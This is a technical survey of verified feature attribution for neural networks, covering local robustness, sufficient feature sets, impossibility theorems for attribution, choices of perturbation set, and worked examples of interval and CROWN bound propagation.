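# Formal guarantees for feature attribution in neural networks through verified perturbation analysis

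## Background: attribution scores and what a verifier can prove

Feature attribution aims to identify which parts of an input drove a machine learning model's output. For a given input and output, an attribution method gives each input feature (a pixel, a word, a column in a table) either a score for how much it mattered or a yes/no mark for whether it mattered. People use the results to debug models, look for bias and decide whether to rely on a prediction. Many of these methods alter the input and record how the output changes, but they can only test a sample of the possible alterations. Verified perturbation analysis instead computes bounds on the output that hold for every input in a chosen set, even an infinite one, so an attribution based on those bounds can come with a proof.

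### Scoring the pixels of a handwritten digit

MNIST is a standard dataset of handwritten digits. Each image has 28 by 28 pixels, so a neural network that classifies these images takes 784 input features, one brightness value per pixel. The network computes ten class scores, one per digit, and predicts the digit with the highest score. Most papers call these scores "logits".

The prediction depends only on the differences between the scores. A margin is the score of the predicted class minus the score of another class. Here there are nine margins, and the prediction holds while all of them are positive. Suppose an image of a "2" gets a score of 8.1 for "2" and 6.4 for "7". The margin against "7" is 1.7, so a change to the image can turn the prediction into "7" only if it lowers this margin by at least 1.7.

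An attribution for this image gives each of the 784 pixels a score, and people usually view the scores as a heat map, or saliency map. The dark background can matter as well as the bright pixels along the pen stroke, which one would expect to score highest. *VERIX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) illustrates this with a "2", where whitening pixels on the left or in the middle may turn the digit into a "0" or a "3". Whether this happens depends on the network, so one can't tell from the image alone.

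Three families of methods produce most of the scores in use. Gradient methods take the derivative of the class score with respect to each pixel, so a pixel scores highly if a tiny change in its brightness changes the class score a lot. The derivative describes only an infinitesimal neighbourhood of the image and is noisy in large vision models. Fel, Ducoffe and colleagues (2022) warn in *Don't Lie to Me! Robust and Efficient Explainability with Verified Perturbation Analysis* that both problems can make its estimates of importance misleading.

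A second family of methods hides parts of the image. Plain occlusion covers one region at a time and records the change in the class score. LIME, the method of *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), cuts the image into patches called superpixels, greys out random subsets of them, and fits a weighted linear regression to the resulting scores. The regression coefficients become the attribution. *RISE* (2018) multiplies the image by many random masks, and a pixel's score is roughly the average prediction over the masks that keep it.

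Shapley values, which come from cooperative game theory, treat the features as players and give each one its average contribution to the output over all combinations of the other features, with fixed weights. For one MNIST pixel there are 2<sup>783</sup> such combinations, so practical tools estimate the average. Boetius, Bassan and colleagues (2026) note in *Verified SHAP* that, as a result, researchers have had exact values to check the estimators against only on toy networks or on other, easier kinds of model.

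### Why people want proof

A perturbation is a change to the input, and the usual complaint about sampling is that there are too many perturbations to test. Fel and colleagues note that an image with 64 segments, each either visible or hidden, has 2<sup>64</sup> possible masks, which is more than 10<sup>19</sup>. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) adopts LIME's default settings of 50 superpixels and 1,000 samples, which cover about one mask in a trillion. If a segment can also take any brightness between visible and hidden, the set of perturbations is infinite.

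RISE does not need to evaluate every possible mask, because it estimates an average. For a probability between 0 and 1, the average over a thousand independent random masks has a standard error of at most 0.016, however many masks exist. Sampling is not enough when an attribution is read as a claim about all perturbations, such as "these pixels fix the prediction" or "that pixel makes no difference". A single exception refutes such a claim, and a random sample can easily miss it.

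*Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher et al., 2026) gives an example in which this happens even for a very simple kind of model. A neural additive model adds up the outputs of small networks, one per feature, so a user can plot each feature's contribution as a curve. In the example, sampled points on the curves suggest that every feature except the first always contributes a positive amount, so fixing the first feature seems enough to keep the total positive. But the second feature's curve dips far enough between the sampled points to flip the classification. Sampling can therefore miss a dip even in a one-dimensional curve, which leaves little reason to trust it in 784 dimensions.

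Anchors samples perturbations to find a few features that, with high probability, fix a model's prediction. *On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models* (La Malfa, Zbrzezny et al., 2021) checked its output on three sentiment-analysis benchmarks and found that the chosen words often failed to keep the prediction fixed when the other words changed within set limits. Anchors aims only for high probability, so a reader who assumes the chosen words are always enough will be wrong fairly often.

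An adversarial attack searches for a counterexample directly instead of waiting for a random sample to hit one. It typically follows gradients towards an altered input that the network classifies differently. If it finds such an input, anyone can check the counterexample by running the network on it. A failed attack doesn't prove that no counterexample exists, because the search may have got stuck, and running more attacks doesn't fix this. Fel and colleagues describe an earlier attack-based method that needed more than 50,000 attacks for a single explanation and still could not rule out a counterexample.

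Tiny changes to an input can produce a very different saliency map while the predicted class stays the same.

How much this matters depends on how people use the attribution. Wu and colleagues imagine a dermatologist using a diagnosis model whose explanation lists only the patient's skin lesions. If patients with similar lesions but different skin tones get different diagnoses, the explanation is false and hides a bias that a reviewer would want to find. It would be impossible to prove that the lesions determine this model's diagnosis over a set of perturbations that includes changes of skin tone, and the failed proof could expose the bias.

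### What a verifier does

Neural network verification is the business of proving that a network has some property for every input in a given set. The property that attribution needs most is local robustness. Let $f_i(x)$ be the score of class $i$ on input $x$, let $c$ be the predicted class, and let $C(x)$ be the perturbation set, meaning the altered inputs over which one wants the guarantee. Often $C(x)$ contains all inputs in which no feature has moved by more than some distance ε. The network is locally robust at $x$ if its predicted class is $c$ everywhere in $C(x)$, which (leaving ties aside) is the same as

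$$\min_{x' \in C(x)} \; \min_{i \neq c} \; \big( f_c(x') - f_i(x') \big) > 0.$$

In words, the margin over every rival stays positive throughout the perturbation set. If brightness runs from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.1, this covers every image whose pixels each differ from the original by at most 0.1.

Local robustness also lets us prove statements about which features matter. A verifier can let some pixels vary within ε and keep the others at their original values. If the network is locally robust over this smaller set of inputs, then the varying pixels cannot change the prediction within those limits, individually or in any combination.

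A verifier is a program that tries to answer such a question. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2025) gives three possible results: the verifier proves robustness, finds a counterexample, or returns undecided. The verifier computes a lower bound on the smallest margin. A positive bound proves robustness, but if the bound is zero or negative, the smallest margin may still be positive because the bound may be loose.

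A verifier is sound if it never reports that a property holds when it doesn't. Testing a thousand random images and then reporting "robust" is not sound. A program that always answers "undecided" is sound but useless, so we also want completeness. A complete verifier is sound and, given enough time, always either proves the property or produces a counterexample.

In practice soundness comes first, as the scoring rules of the field's annual competition show. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit, for instance an MNIST classifier with one image and one value of ε. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a correct answer earned 10 points, running out of time earned nothing, and a wrong answer lost 150. When two tools disagreed, the one reporting a violation had to supply a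 counterexample that the organisers could run. The 2026 winner was α,β-CROWN, which several attribution methods also use as their verifier.

Completeness is harder to get because of the ReLU, the standard building block $\text{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$. Each ReLU is either active and passes its input through, or inactive and outputs zero. Once every ReLU's case is fixed, the network is linear on that piece of the input space, and linear programming answers the question quickly. But $n$ ReLUs give up to $2^n$ combinations of cases. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, worked on aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs each, for which $2^{300}$ is about $10^{90}$.

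Katz and colleagues also argued that no clever shortcut will work in every case, because deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete. Their argument turns a known hard problem, 3-SAT, into a question about a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each joining three true/false variables (or their negations) with "or", and the problem is to decide whether some assignment makes every clause true. With 1 for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU computes a clause:

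$$y = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - q_1 - q_2 - q_3).$$

Each clause's output is 1 if at least one of its three inputs is 1, and 0 if all of them are 0. The sum of the clause outputs can reach the number of clauses if and only if the formula has a solution. A program that could always tell quickly whether the network can reach that total would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly.

A network's inputs are real numbers, so the construction has to force them to be 0 or 1. The 2017 proof tried to do this by requiring $\text{ReLU}(\delta - x) + \text{ReLU}(x - 1 + \delta)$ to lie between 0 and δ, for a small number δ. At $x = 1/2$ both terms are zero, so one half also satisfies the condition. With every input at one half, every clause comes out as 1, and even a formula with no solution appears to have one. Requiring the sum to equal exactly δ fixes this, since the only inputs between 0 and 1 that then pass are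 the two endpoints. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, repaired the proof, along with a second gap concerning the size of the counterexamples. They also showed that the problem stays NP-hard even for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output.

NP-hardness is a worst-case result. Unless P equals NP, no algorithm can settle every such question in polynomial time, but many individual questions are much easier. Over a small perturbation set, many ReLUs stay active or stay inactive throughout, so only the rest need splitting into cases. Katz and colleagues found that their search could ignore many of the ReLUs, which let them handle 300 when earlier dedicated tools had managed 10 or 20. A sound but incomplete verifier skips the splitting and accepts that some of its answers will be "undecided". Even complete verifiers leave some questions undecided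 on large networks because, as De Palma and colleagues stress, users have to impose time limits. Running time is a bigger problem for attribution than for a single robustness check, since explaining one prediction can take hundreds of these questions.

### From twenty neurons to hundreds of thousands

The first attributions with guarantees were for very small networks. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018), in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, computed abductive explanations for networks with one hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons. For networks that only had to tell two MNIST digits apart, an explanation took about 53 seconds on average to compute and kept about 500 of the 784 pixels (64%). These explanations were correct but too large to be very informative.

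Ignatiev and colleagues allowed the remaining features to take any value. La Malfa and colleagues limited the changes to a set distance and applied the idea to texts of up to 100 words. Two systems for images, EVA and VeriX, followed in 2022 and 2023. EVA, from Fel and colleagues, scores features with verified bounds. VeriX, from Wu and colleagues, proves that a set of pixels determines the prediction.

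Work in 2025 and 2026 has mostly focused on larger networks and new kinds of guarantee. De Palma and colleagues scaled to convolutional networks with about 230,000 ReLUs. *FAME* (2026) produced formal explanations for a ResNet, a deeper image architecture, on the small colour photographs of the CIFAR-10 dataset. Boetius and colleagues extended verified bounds to Shapley values. Bassan and colleagues instead chose a model that is easier to explain, the neural additive model, and *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) extended that work to models in which features interact. Everyday practice has changed much less. Refaeli and colleagues still describe LIME, Shapley estimates and gradient-based scores as the standard tools, and none of these comes with a proof.

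## Stating the guarantee and the perturbations it covers

Researchers use "guarantee" for at least five different claims about an attribution, and proving one usually doesn't establish the others. Each proof covers only the perturbation set the researchers chose, and a different choice can turn an informative explanation into an empty one.

### Five meanings of "guarantee"

A toy classifier is enough to separate the five claims. It takes two inputs, ignores the first one, and has only two classes, so there is a single margin:

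$$m(x_1, x_2) = |x_2| - 0.01.$$

The prediction fails only when $x_2$ is within 0.01 of zero. If the perturbation set $C(x)$ lets each coordinate of the input $x = (0.4, 0.4)$ move by up to 0.5, then $x_2$ ranges from −0.1 to 0.9, which includes the region where the prediction fails.

The most basic claim is an output bound:

$$\ell_i \le f_i(x') \le u_i \quad \text{for every } x' \in C(x).$$

For every input in the perturbation set, the score of class $i$ lies between $\ell_i$ and $u_i$. One can bound a margin in the same way, and in the toy case it lies between −0.01 and 0.89. These bounds are as tight as possible, but they don't determine the prediction because zero lies between them.

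A stronger claim is that a set $S$ of features is sufficient:

$$f_c(x') > f_i(x') \quad \text{for every } i \neq c \text{ and every } x' \in C(x) \text{ with } x'_S = x_S.$$

A feature set $S$ is sufficient if the predicted class stays the same when the features in $S$ keep their values and the others vary in any way within the perturbation set. In the toy case, $\{2\}$ is sufficient but $\{1\}$ is not, because keeping $x_1$ fixed and setting $x_2 = 0$ gives a margin of −0.01. Proving that $S$ is sufficient means proving local robustness over the inputs in the perturbation set that agree with $x$ on $S$.

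The third claim concerns a numerical score. Someone defines a quantity exactly, such as the Shapley value $\phi_j$ of feature $j$ relative to a particular reference input, and proves an interval for it:

$$L_j \le \phi_j(f, x) \le U_j.$$

The true value of the defined quantity lies between $L_j$ and $U_j$, even if computing it exactly would take too long. If the toy example's reference input is $(-0.4, -0.4)$, the margin is 0.39 at the input, at the reference, and at both mixtures of the two, so both features have a Shapley value of exactly 0. An interval around that value can have zero width, even though one feature decides the prediction and the other has no effect on it.

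Stability of the attribution is a claim about the scores at other inputs. If $A(x)$ is the vector of scores at $x$ and τ is a tolerance, it requires

$$\lVert A(x') - A(x) \rVert \le \tau \quad \text{for every } x' \in C(x).$$

An attribution is stable if no perturbation in the set moves its scores by more than τ. Gradient attribution badly fails this condition in the toy case, where feature 2 scores 1 at the original input and −1 at $x_2 = -0.05$, even though the predicted class is the same at both points. The set $\{2\}$ is still sufficient. Stability alone does not make a method useful, since one that gives every feature the same score on every input is perfectly stable.

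Finally, any of these claims can come with a probability attached. For a set of features, this usually looks like

$$\Pr_{x' \sim D}\big[\text{the predicted class at } x' \text{ is } c \;\big|\; x'_S = x_S\big] \ge 1 - \delta,$$

where $D$ is some distribution over the perturbation set. If $D$ is uniform, fixing feature 1 in the toy case preserves the prediction with probability 98%, although $\{1\}$ isn't sufficient. A hundred random draws would miss the exception about 13% of the time. So a claim based on sampling needs a second probability, for the chance that the sample itself was misleading, and a reader should ask for both numbers and for $D$.

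An explanation can preserve the prediction with high probability without being sufficient, and the size of this gap depends on the model. Anchors reports the probability above as its "precision". La Malfa and colleagues checked its word sets on film reviews. For fully connected networks, the average precision was 0.996, but only 12.5% of the sets were sufficient over the study's perturbation set. For convolutional networks, the precision was 0.995 and none of the sets was sufficient. Wu and colleagues tested Anchors on MNIST by overlaying each explanation on other images. After 10 overlays, 85% of the explanations had kept the prediction every time, but after 1,000 only 37% had.

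### What the impossibility theorems rule out

The toy's two zero scores are an instance of a general problem. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, studied attribution methods with two properties. The first is completeness: the scores add up to the difference between the output at $x$ and the average output over a baseline distribution μ,

$$\sum_j \phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X \sim \mu} f(X).$$

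The second property is a fairly weak form of linearity. If the model is a sum of functions of one feature each, each feature should get the score it would get if its own function were the whole model. SHAP, the best-known tool for Shapley values, has both properties. So does Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a straight line from a baseline to the input.

Now suppose a user wants to know how the output changes when feature $j$ moves by up to δ from its current value, with the other features fixed. There are two hypotheses, for example that the output rises with the feature and that it falls. The user has to choose between them using only the attribution. Let specificity be the probability of correctly accepting the first hypothesis, in the worst case over all models for which it is true, and let sensitivity be the same for the second. For every complete and linear method,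 and every way of reading its scores,

$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1.$$

Tossing a coin gives ½ + ½ = 1, so nobody can do better than guessing.

The theorem makes two further mild assumptions. The baseline distribution must put some probability outside the δ-neighbourhood of $x_j$. The class of models must be rich enough to combine any behaviour near $x$ with linear pieces elsewhere, which ReLU networks of moderate size can do.

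The proof uses this freedom away from $x$. The toy margin $|x_2| - 0.01$ and a second margin, $0.79 - |x_2|$, both equal 0.39 at $x_2 = \pm 0.4$, so with the same reference input as before, every complete and linear method gives feature 2 a score of zero in both models. But near 0.4 the first margin rises with $x_2$ and the second falls. The general proof extends this to any score by keeping the desired behaviour near $x$ and adjusting the model elsewhere until the baseline average produces the required number.

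A positive score therefore need not mean that raising the feature raises the output, and a score of zero need not mean that the feature is irrelevant. People do read scores this way. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials in which researchers concluded that eligibility criteria with Shapley values near zero had no effect on the measured survival benefit.

The proof concerns the worst case over all models, and trained networks could be much better behaved. Bilodeau and colleagues address this in two ways. First, they look at very simple models, such as $f(x) = ax^2 - x$ with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution. At $x = 1$, with a baseline of mean zero and variance between ½ and 1, the score has the wrong sign for the local slope in more than 28% of models. Second, they trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets and tested whether the scores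 predicted the effect of moving a feature by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to guessing almost everywhere. Plain gradients, LIME and a smoothed gradient method sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but were also near guessing on images. I find the second reply more convincing because it concerns trained networks.

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that in a small enough neighbourhood, the plain gradient always distinguishes a model that is sensitive to a feature from one that is not. Complete and linear methods fail at this task because the model's behaviour at a distant baseline still affects their scores.

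SHAP and Integrated Gradients satisfy completeness and linearity together, and the theorems limit what a user can infer from their scores. Some later work instead describes the theorems as showing that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once, as in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026). *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) does establish a conflict between properties, with a computer-checked proof that no feature ranking can be faithful, stable and complete when features are strongly correlated.

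Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, respond by keeping linearity and dropping completeness, which they consider too restrictive. They define scores for simple functions that equal 1 inside a box and 0 outside it, then add these up to cover any continuous model. In their two-feature example, the score of feature 1 is the model's output averaged over all values of feature 2. The theorem does not apply to these scores, but the underlying problem remains. On inputs between 0 and 1, the models $f = x_1$ and $f = 1 - x_1$ get identical scores at $x_1 = 0.5$, though one rises and the other falls.

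Of the five claims, the theorems mainly affect proved scores. An interval for a Shapley value remains correct, but even a zero-width interval doesn't show how the model behaves near $x$. Output bounds and sufficient sets are unaffected, since they describe the model's behaviour directly. A proof of stability also remains valid, although a stable score can be as uninformative as an unstable one. Stability has a separate problem, which Bilodeau and colleagues credit to Fokkema and others. Near a decision boundary, attributions that vary continuously with the input can fail to show a user which way to change a feature.

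Probabilistic claims are safe if they come from evaluating the model itself, which Bilodeau and colleagues recommend. In their example, a watermark might appear in ten pixels, and the model's output can't change faster than its input. About 20,000 evaluations are enough to detect, with over 90% probability and no false alarms, whether a 5% change to those pixels can move the output by more than 1%. The number of evaluations grows exponentially with the number of pixels, so this approach soon becomes impractical.

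### Norm, radius and the two empty cases

The usual perturbation set is a ball around the input, defined by a norm and a radius ε. With the $\ell_\infty$ norm, every feature can move by up to ε independently of the others. The $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ norms instead limit the combined change across all features. If all 784 pixels of an MNIST image change by 0.1, which an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 0.1 allows, the $\ell_2$ distance is $0.1 \times \sqrt{784} = 2.8$. An $\ell_2$ ball of that radius also contains images in which seven pixels flip from black to white, so the same ε allows very different perturbations under different norms.

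The radius can determine whether there is an explanation at all. Wu and colleagues show this with VeriX on an MNIST "0". At ε = 100%, where a free pixel can take any brightness, VeriX can prove only some of the pixels irrelevant and keeps the rest in the sufficient set. More pixels are irrelevant at 10%, and still more at 5%, where the remaining pixels roughly trace the digit. At 1%, every pixel is irrelevant, which leaves none in the sufficient set.

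A larger ball contains the smaller one, so a set that is sufficient at a large radius is also sufficient at any smaller radius. The size of the minimum sufficient set therefore never falls as ε grows, and the size of an explanation means little without the radius. For example, VeriX explanations averaged 181 pixels on MNIST at ε = 5% and 357 on traffic signs at 0.5%, but these numbers don't show which network relies on more of its input.

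At a radius of 1%, the "0" has an empty sufficient set because the network is locally robust and the prediction holds with no features fixed. An empty set does not show which pixels matter, so finding them requires a larger radius. In the toy case, the set is empty for every ε below 0.39. From 0.39 on, $x_2$ can reach the bad region, and feature 2 enters the set.

The opposite extreme is a sufficient set that contains every feature. This happens when each feature can change the prediction on its own, so none can be left free. The guarantee is then trivially true, since fixing everything leaves only the original input. La Malfa and colleagues found this with the review "the gorgeously elaborate continuation of the lord of the rings". With a ball around each word's vector, the smallest sufficient set was already the whole review at ε = 0.1.

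No formula gives the right radius. Wu and colleagues suggest computing explanations at several radii and colouring each pixel by the radius at which it becomes irrelevant, so the user can at least see how much the explanation depends on ε. In some applications the physical setting helps in choosing a radius. For a network that estimates an aircraft's position on a taxiway from camera images, they used 5% to represent modest variations such as changes in brightness with the weather.

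### Groups of pixels and fixed baselines

A feature can be a single pixel or a group of pixels. EVA, the method of Fel and colleagues, can score a region such as a dog's head by comparing the bounds when every pixel varies with the bounds when that region stays fixed. This captures interactions between pixels that have little effect individually. Grouping also makes the search much smaller, because a 224-by-224 photograph has 50,176 pixels but only 64 patches of 28 by 28. However, a minimal set of patches may contain many pixels that the prediction doesn't need. Automatic grouping can also fail, as in one of Wu and colleagues' traffic-sign images, where strong background light distorted the segments and the explanation from Anchors included an area outside the sign.

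Methods that hide parts of an image usually replace them with a fixed baseline, such as black or grey, so each feature has only two possible states. Fel and colleagues point out that a grey mask has no effect on a pixel that is already grey, so the method will underestimate that pixel's importance. The choice of baseline also affects a common test for comparing attribution methods, which removes pixels in order of their scores and records how the prediction changes. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) found that any given baseline favours certain methods over others.

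Proofs are still possible with fixed baselines. In *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing*, Xue, Alur and Wong (2023) hold the selected features fixed and let each other feature either keep its original value or be set to zero. They call an explanation "stable" if no such combination changes the predicted class. Stability in this sense means that the selected features are sufficient for the prediction, not that the attribution scores stay the same.

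Their example shows why the claim is hard to satisfy. An image classifier predicts "goldfish" from the 25% of the image that SHAP scores highest, but adding back a single patch changes the prediction to "axolotl". With 16 of 64 patches selected, there are 2<sup>48</sup> combinations of the remaining patches to check. Xue and colleagues therefore use weaker versions of the claim, which only cover adding at most $r$ features to the explanation or removing at most $r$ from the full image.

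A ball avoids the grey-pixel problem because it allows changes in both directions and needs no special value. But unless ε is large, it doesn't contain a copy of the image with a region blacked out, so masking and the slight brightness changes in a small ball need separate proofs.

### Unrealistic inputs

Most points in a ball around a photograph are that photograph with independent noise added to every pixel, and real photographs don't differ from one another in this way. Masking also produces unrealistic inputs. How much this matters depends on the claim being made.

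A proof that a set of features is sufficient remains valid even if the ball includes unrealistic inputs, because a prediction that holds over the whole ball also holds for the realistic images inside it. But unrealistic inputs can make the set larger than necessary, since the verifier may keep a feature because of a counterexample that would never occur in practice. Output bounds likewise remain correct but may be wider than the realistic range.

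For attribution scores, unrealistic inputs enter through the definition of the score. Sarpong and Commey set out three ways to define the value of a set $S$ when the other features, $\bar S$, are "absent". The first inserts a fixed reference $r$, giving $f(x_S, r_{\bar S})$. The second averages this over many references, which can combine one person's height with another person's weight. The third averages only over inputs that fit the known features, $\mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S]$. This stays close to real data but requires estimating the conditional distribution, and Bilodeau and colleagues cite work showing that it can give large scores to features the model ignores. The second and third definitions generally agree only when the features are independent, so a proved interval for one need not contain the other.

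### Word substitutions and domain knowledge

The perturbation set is harder to choose for text, because a word can't change by 5%. These language models represent each word as a vector, and most points in a ball around that vector correspond to no word. La Malfa and colleagues therefore prefer a set based on actual substitutes. For each word, they find the $k$ words with the nearest vectors and take the smallest axis-aligned box that contains those vectors. A proof that covers the boxes for all the free words also covers every combination of the substitutes.

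The box is continuous and contains points between words, although Wu and colleagues describe it as discrete. Its continuity makes it convenient for a verifier, but some counterexamples may be texts that nobody could write. This may partly explain why Anchors did poorly in La Malfa and colleagues' tests, where $k$ was 15 or 25.

The choice of word vectors also affects which replacements the guarantee covers. La Malfa and colleagues trained theirs on the sentiment task, which places words with similar sentiment close together. Their guarantee therefore covers replacements that the model already treats as similar, which are not necessarily synonyms. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2019) instead uses a separate set of word vectors to decide which substitutions to allow. It also identifies two problems with substitution rules from earlier work. If a language model has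 to approve each change in context, changing one word can alter which changes are allowed elsewhere. If an attacker can replace the same word repeatedly, the meaning can drift far from the original.

Domain knowledge can restrict the perturbations further. To test for bias, La Malfa and colleagues let only protected words vary, such as the names of people in a film review. If varying these words can change the prediction, every sufficient set must contain at least one of them. The reverse also holds, so searching for a sufficient set that excludes protected words also tests for bias. They found this kind of bias in predictions for two film reviews, but one case used boxes around 375 neighbours per word, which allow far less similar substitutes than boxes around 15 or 25.

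Users may also care about some errors more than others. In *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods*, Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2026) give the example of a stop sign, which is much more dangerous to mistake for a 60 km/h limit than for a "no passing" sign. Their method, ViTaX, finds the pixels most likely to cause the dangerous mistake and proves that changing only those pixels by up to ε can't make the network classify the sign as a 60 km/h limit. This is almost the reverse of a sufficient set, where the listed pixels stay fixed and all the others vary. The core condition compares the stop sign with only one other class, so the same changes could still turn it into a "no passing" sign.

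## Computing output bounds that hold for every perturbation

Most verifiers bound a network's output over a whole perturbation set by following the set through the network layer by layer. The exact set of values a layer can produce soon becomes too complicated to store, so the verifier replaces it with a simpler shape that is certain to contain it. Boxes need the least computation but give the loosest bounds. Linear functions need more computation but give much tighter bounds, and splitting the problem into cases can recover the exact answer if there is enough time.

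### An example network

A network with two inputs is small enough to check by hand. Its class scores are

$$f_1(x) = \text{ReLU}(2x_1 + x_2), \qquad f_2(x) = \text{ReLU}(2x_1) + 0.7,$$

and the input is $(1, 1)$. The scores there are 3 and 2.7, so the network predicts class 1 with a margin of 0.3. Each ReLU is one hidden neuron. Let $z_1 = 2x_1 + x_2$ and $z_2 = 2x_1$ be the values that enter the two neurons, and let $h_1$ and $h_2$ be the values that come out. The perturbation set lets each input move by up to ε, independently of the other.

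While both neurons are active, the two $2x_1$ terms cancel and the margin is $x_2 - 0.7$, so the prediction holds for every ε below 0.3 and can fail beyond that. The worked figures use ε = 0.5 and ε = 1.5, and counterexamples exist at both radii. Any correct lower bound on the margin is therefore negative, and the methods differ in how far their bounds fall below the true minimum.

### Interval propagation

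Interval bound propagation (IBP) keeps a lower and an upper limit for each neuron separately. Suppose the inputs to a layer $z = Wx + b$ have centre $\mu$ and can each move by the corresponding entry of $r$. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, compute the centre and radius of the outputs as

$$\mu' = W\mu + b, \qquad r' = |W|\,r,$$

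where $|W|$ contains the absolute values of the weights. A ReLU never decreases, so applying it to both ends of an interval gives the new interval. The whole computation costs about as much as running the network twice.

At ε = 0.5, $z_1$ has centre 3 and radius $2 \times 0.5 + 1 \times 0.5 = 1.5$, while $z_2$ has centre 2 and radius 1. The intervals are $[1.5, 4.5]$ and $[1, 3]$. Both are positive, so the ReLUs change nothing, and the class scores lie in $[1.5, 4.5]$ and $[1.7, 3.7]$. Subtracting these intervals gives a lower bound of $1.5 - 3.7 = -2.2$ and an upper bound of $4.5 - 1.7 = 2.8$ on the margin. Its true range is $[-0.2, 0.8]$, because the margin equals $x_2 - 0.7$.

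Both score intervals are exact, so bounding each score separately can't give a better lower bound on their difference than −2.2. The first score falls to 1.5 only if $x_1 = 0.5$, and the second rises to 3.7 only if $x_1 = 1.5$. No input does both, but separate intervals don't account for this. In this network, they prove robustness only while $3 - 3\varepsilon > 2.7 + 2\varepsilon$, or $\varepsilon < 0.06$, which is a fifth of the true radius.

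It's therefore better to bound the margin directly. Gowal and colleagues merge the subtraction of the two scores into the network's last linear layer before computing any bounds. If a hidden neuron $h$ lies between 0 and 1 and the scores are $3h$ and $2h$, subtracting their intervals gives $[-2, 3]$, whereas subtracting the scores first leaves $h$ and gives $[0, 1]$. Merging adds almost no computation, but it doesn't tighten the bound for the example network, whose two scores use different neurons. The bound there is loose because $z_1$ and $z_2$, one layer earlier, are bounded separately even though both depend on $x_1$.

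The error in interval bounds can grow exponentially with depth, because each layer can loosen the bounds further. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, give the example of $y_1 = x_1 + x_2$ and $y_2 = x_1 - x_2$, with both inputs between −1 and 1. The sum $y_1 + y_2$ equals $2x_1$ and stays in $[-2, 2]$, but interval arithmetic gives $[-4, 4]$.

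Training can greatly reduce this looseness. Gowal and colleagues trained networks to do well on the worst case that the intervals allow. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, their verified error, the share of test images that are misclassified or not proven robust, was 8.05%, against 19.32% for the best earlier method. They measured this with an exact solver, so the improvement does not merely reflect how tight the intervals were. On ImageNet photographs shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, the verified error was still 93.87%, even at ε = 1/255. Intervals alone are likely to be too loose for explaining an ordinarily trained deep network.

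### Linear bounds and the uncertain ReLU

CROWN, the method of Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, bounds the output with linear functions of the original input. This preserves the connection through $x_1$ that intervals lose. An active ReLU is already linear, and so is an inactive one. Only an uncertain ReLU, whose input $z$ can be negative or positive, needs an approximation. If $z$ lies between $l < 0$ and $u > 0$, then

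$$\lambda z \;\le\; \text{ReLU}(z) \;\le\; \frac{u}{u-l}\,(z - l), \qquad 0 \le \lambda \le 1.$$

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph over this range. The lower line passes through the origin and has an adjustable slope λ.

CROWN starts from the margin, written as a weighted sum of the last hidden neurons, and works backwards. For a lower bound, it replaces each neuron that has a positive weight with its lower line and each neuron that has a negative weight with its upper line. It then substitutes the formula for $z$ in terms of the layer before, collects terms and repeats. At the input layer, what remains is a single linear function $a \cdot x + b$ that never exceeds the margin. Its minimum over the perturbation set has a closed form:

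$$a \cdot x_0 + b - \varepsilon \lVert a \rVert_1,$$

where $x_0$ is the original input and $\lVert a \rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients. (This is for a set in which every feature moves by up to ε. For an $\ell_2$ ball, the $\ell_2$ norm of $a$ takes its place.)

At ε = 0.5 neither neuron is uncertain, so the backward pass gives $x_2 - 0.7$ with no approximation. The lower bound is $1 - 0.7 - 0.5 = -0.2$ and the upper bound is 0.8, both exact. More generally, Boetius and colleagues state that linear bound propagation adds no error when it composes linear functions.

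At ε = 1.5, each input ranges from −0.5 to 2.5. Then $z_1$ lies in $[-1.5, 7.5]$ and $z_2$ in $[-1, 5]$, so both neurons are uncertain. The interval bounds allow $h_1 = 0$ and $h_2 = 5$ at the same time, which gives a margin of $0 - 5 - 0.7 = -5.7$.

For CROWN, $h_1$ has a positive weight in the margin and needs a lower line. The usual rule sets λ = 1 if $u$ is larger than $-l$ and λ = 0 otherwise. Since 7.5 is larger than 1.5, the line is $h_1 \ge z_1$. The other neuron has a negative weight and needs the chord, $h_2 \le \tfrac{5}{6}(z_2 + 1)$. Substituting both gives

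$$\text{margin} \;\ge\; (2x_1 + x_2) - \tfrac{5}{6}(2x_1 + 1) - 0.7 \;=\; \tfrac{1}{3}x_1 + x_2 - 1.533.$$

This function equals −0.2 at the original input, and its coefficients add up to 4/3, so its minimum is $-0.2 - 1.5 \times \tfrac{4}{3} = -2.2$. This bound is much tighter than −5.7 but still well below the true minimum of −1.2, which occurs when $x_2 = -0.5$ and $x_1$ is at least 0.25. Both neurons are then active, and the margin is $-0.5 - 0.7 = -1.2$. For smaller $x_1$ the margin is higher.

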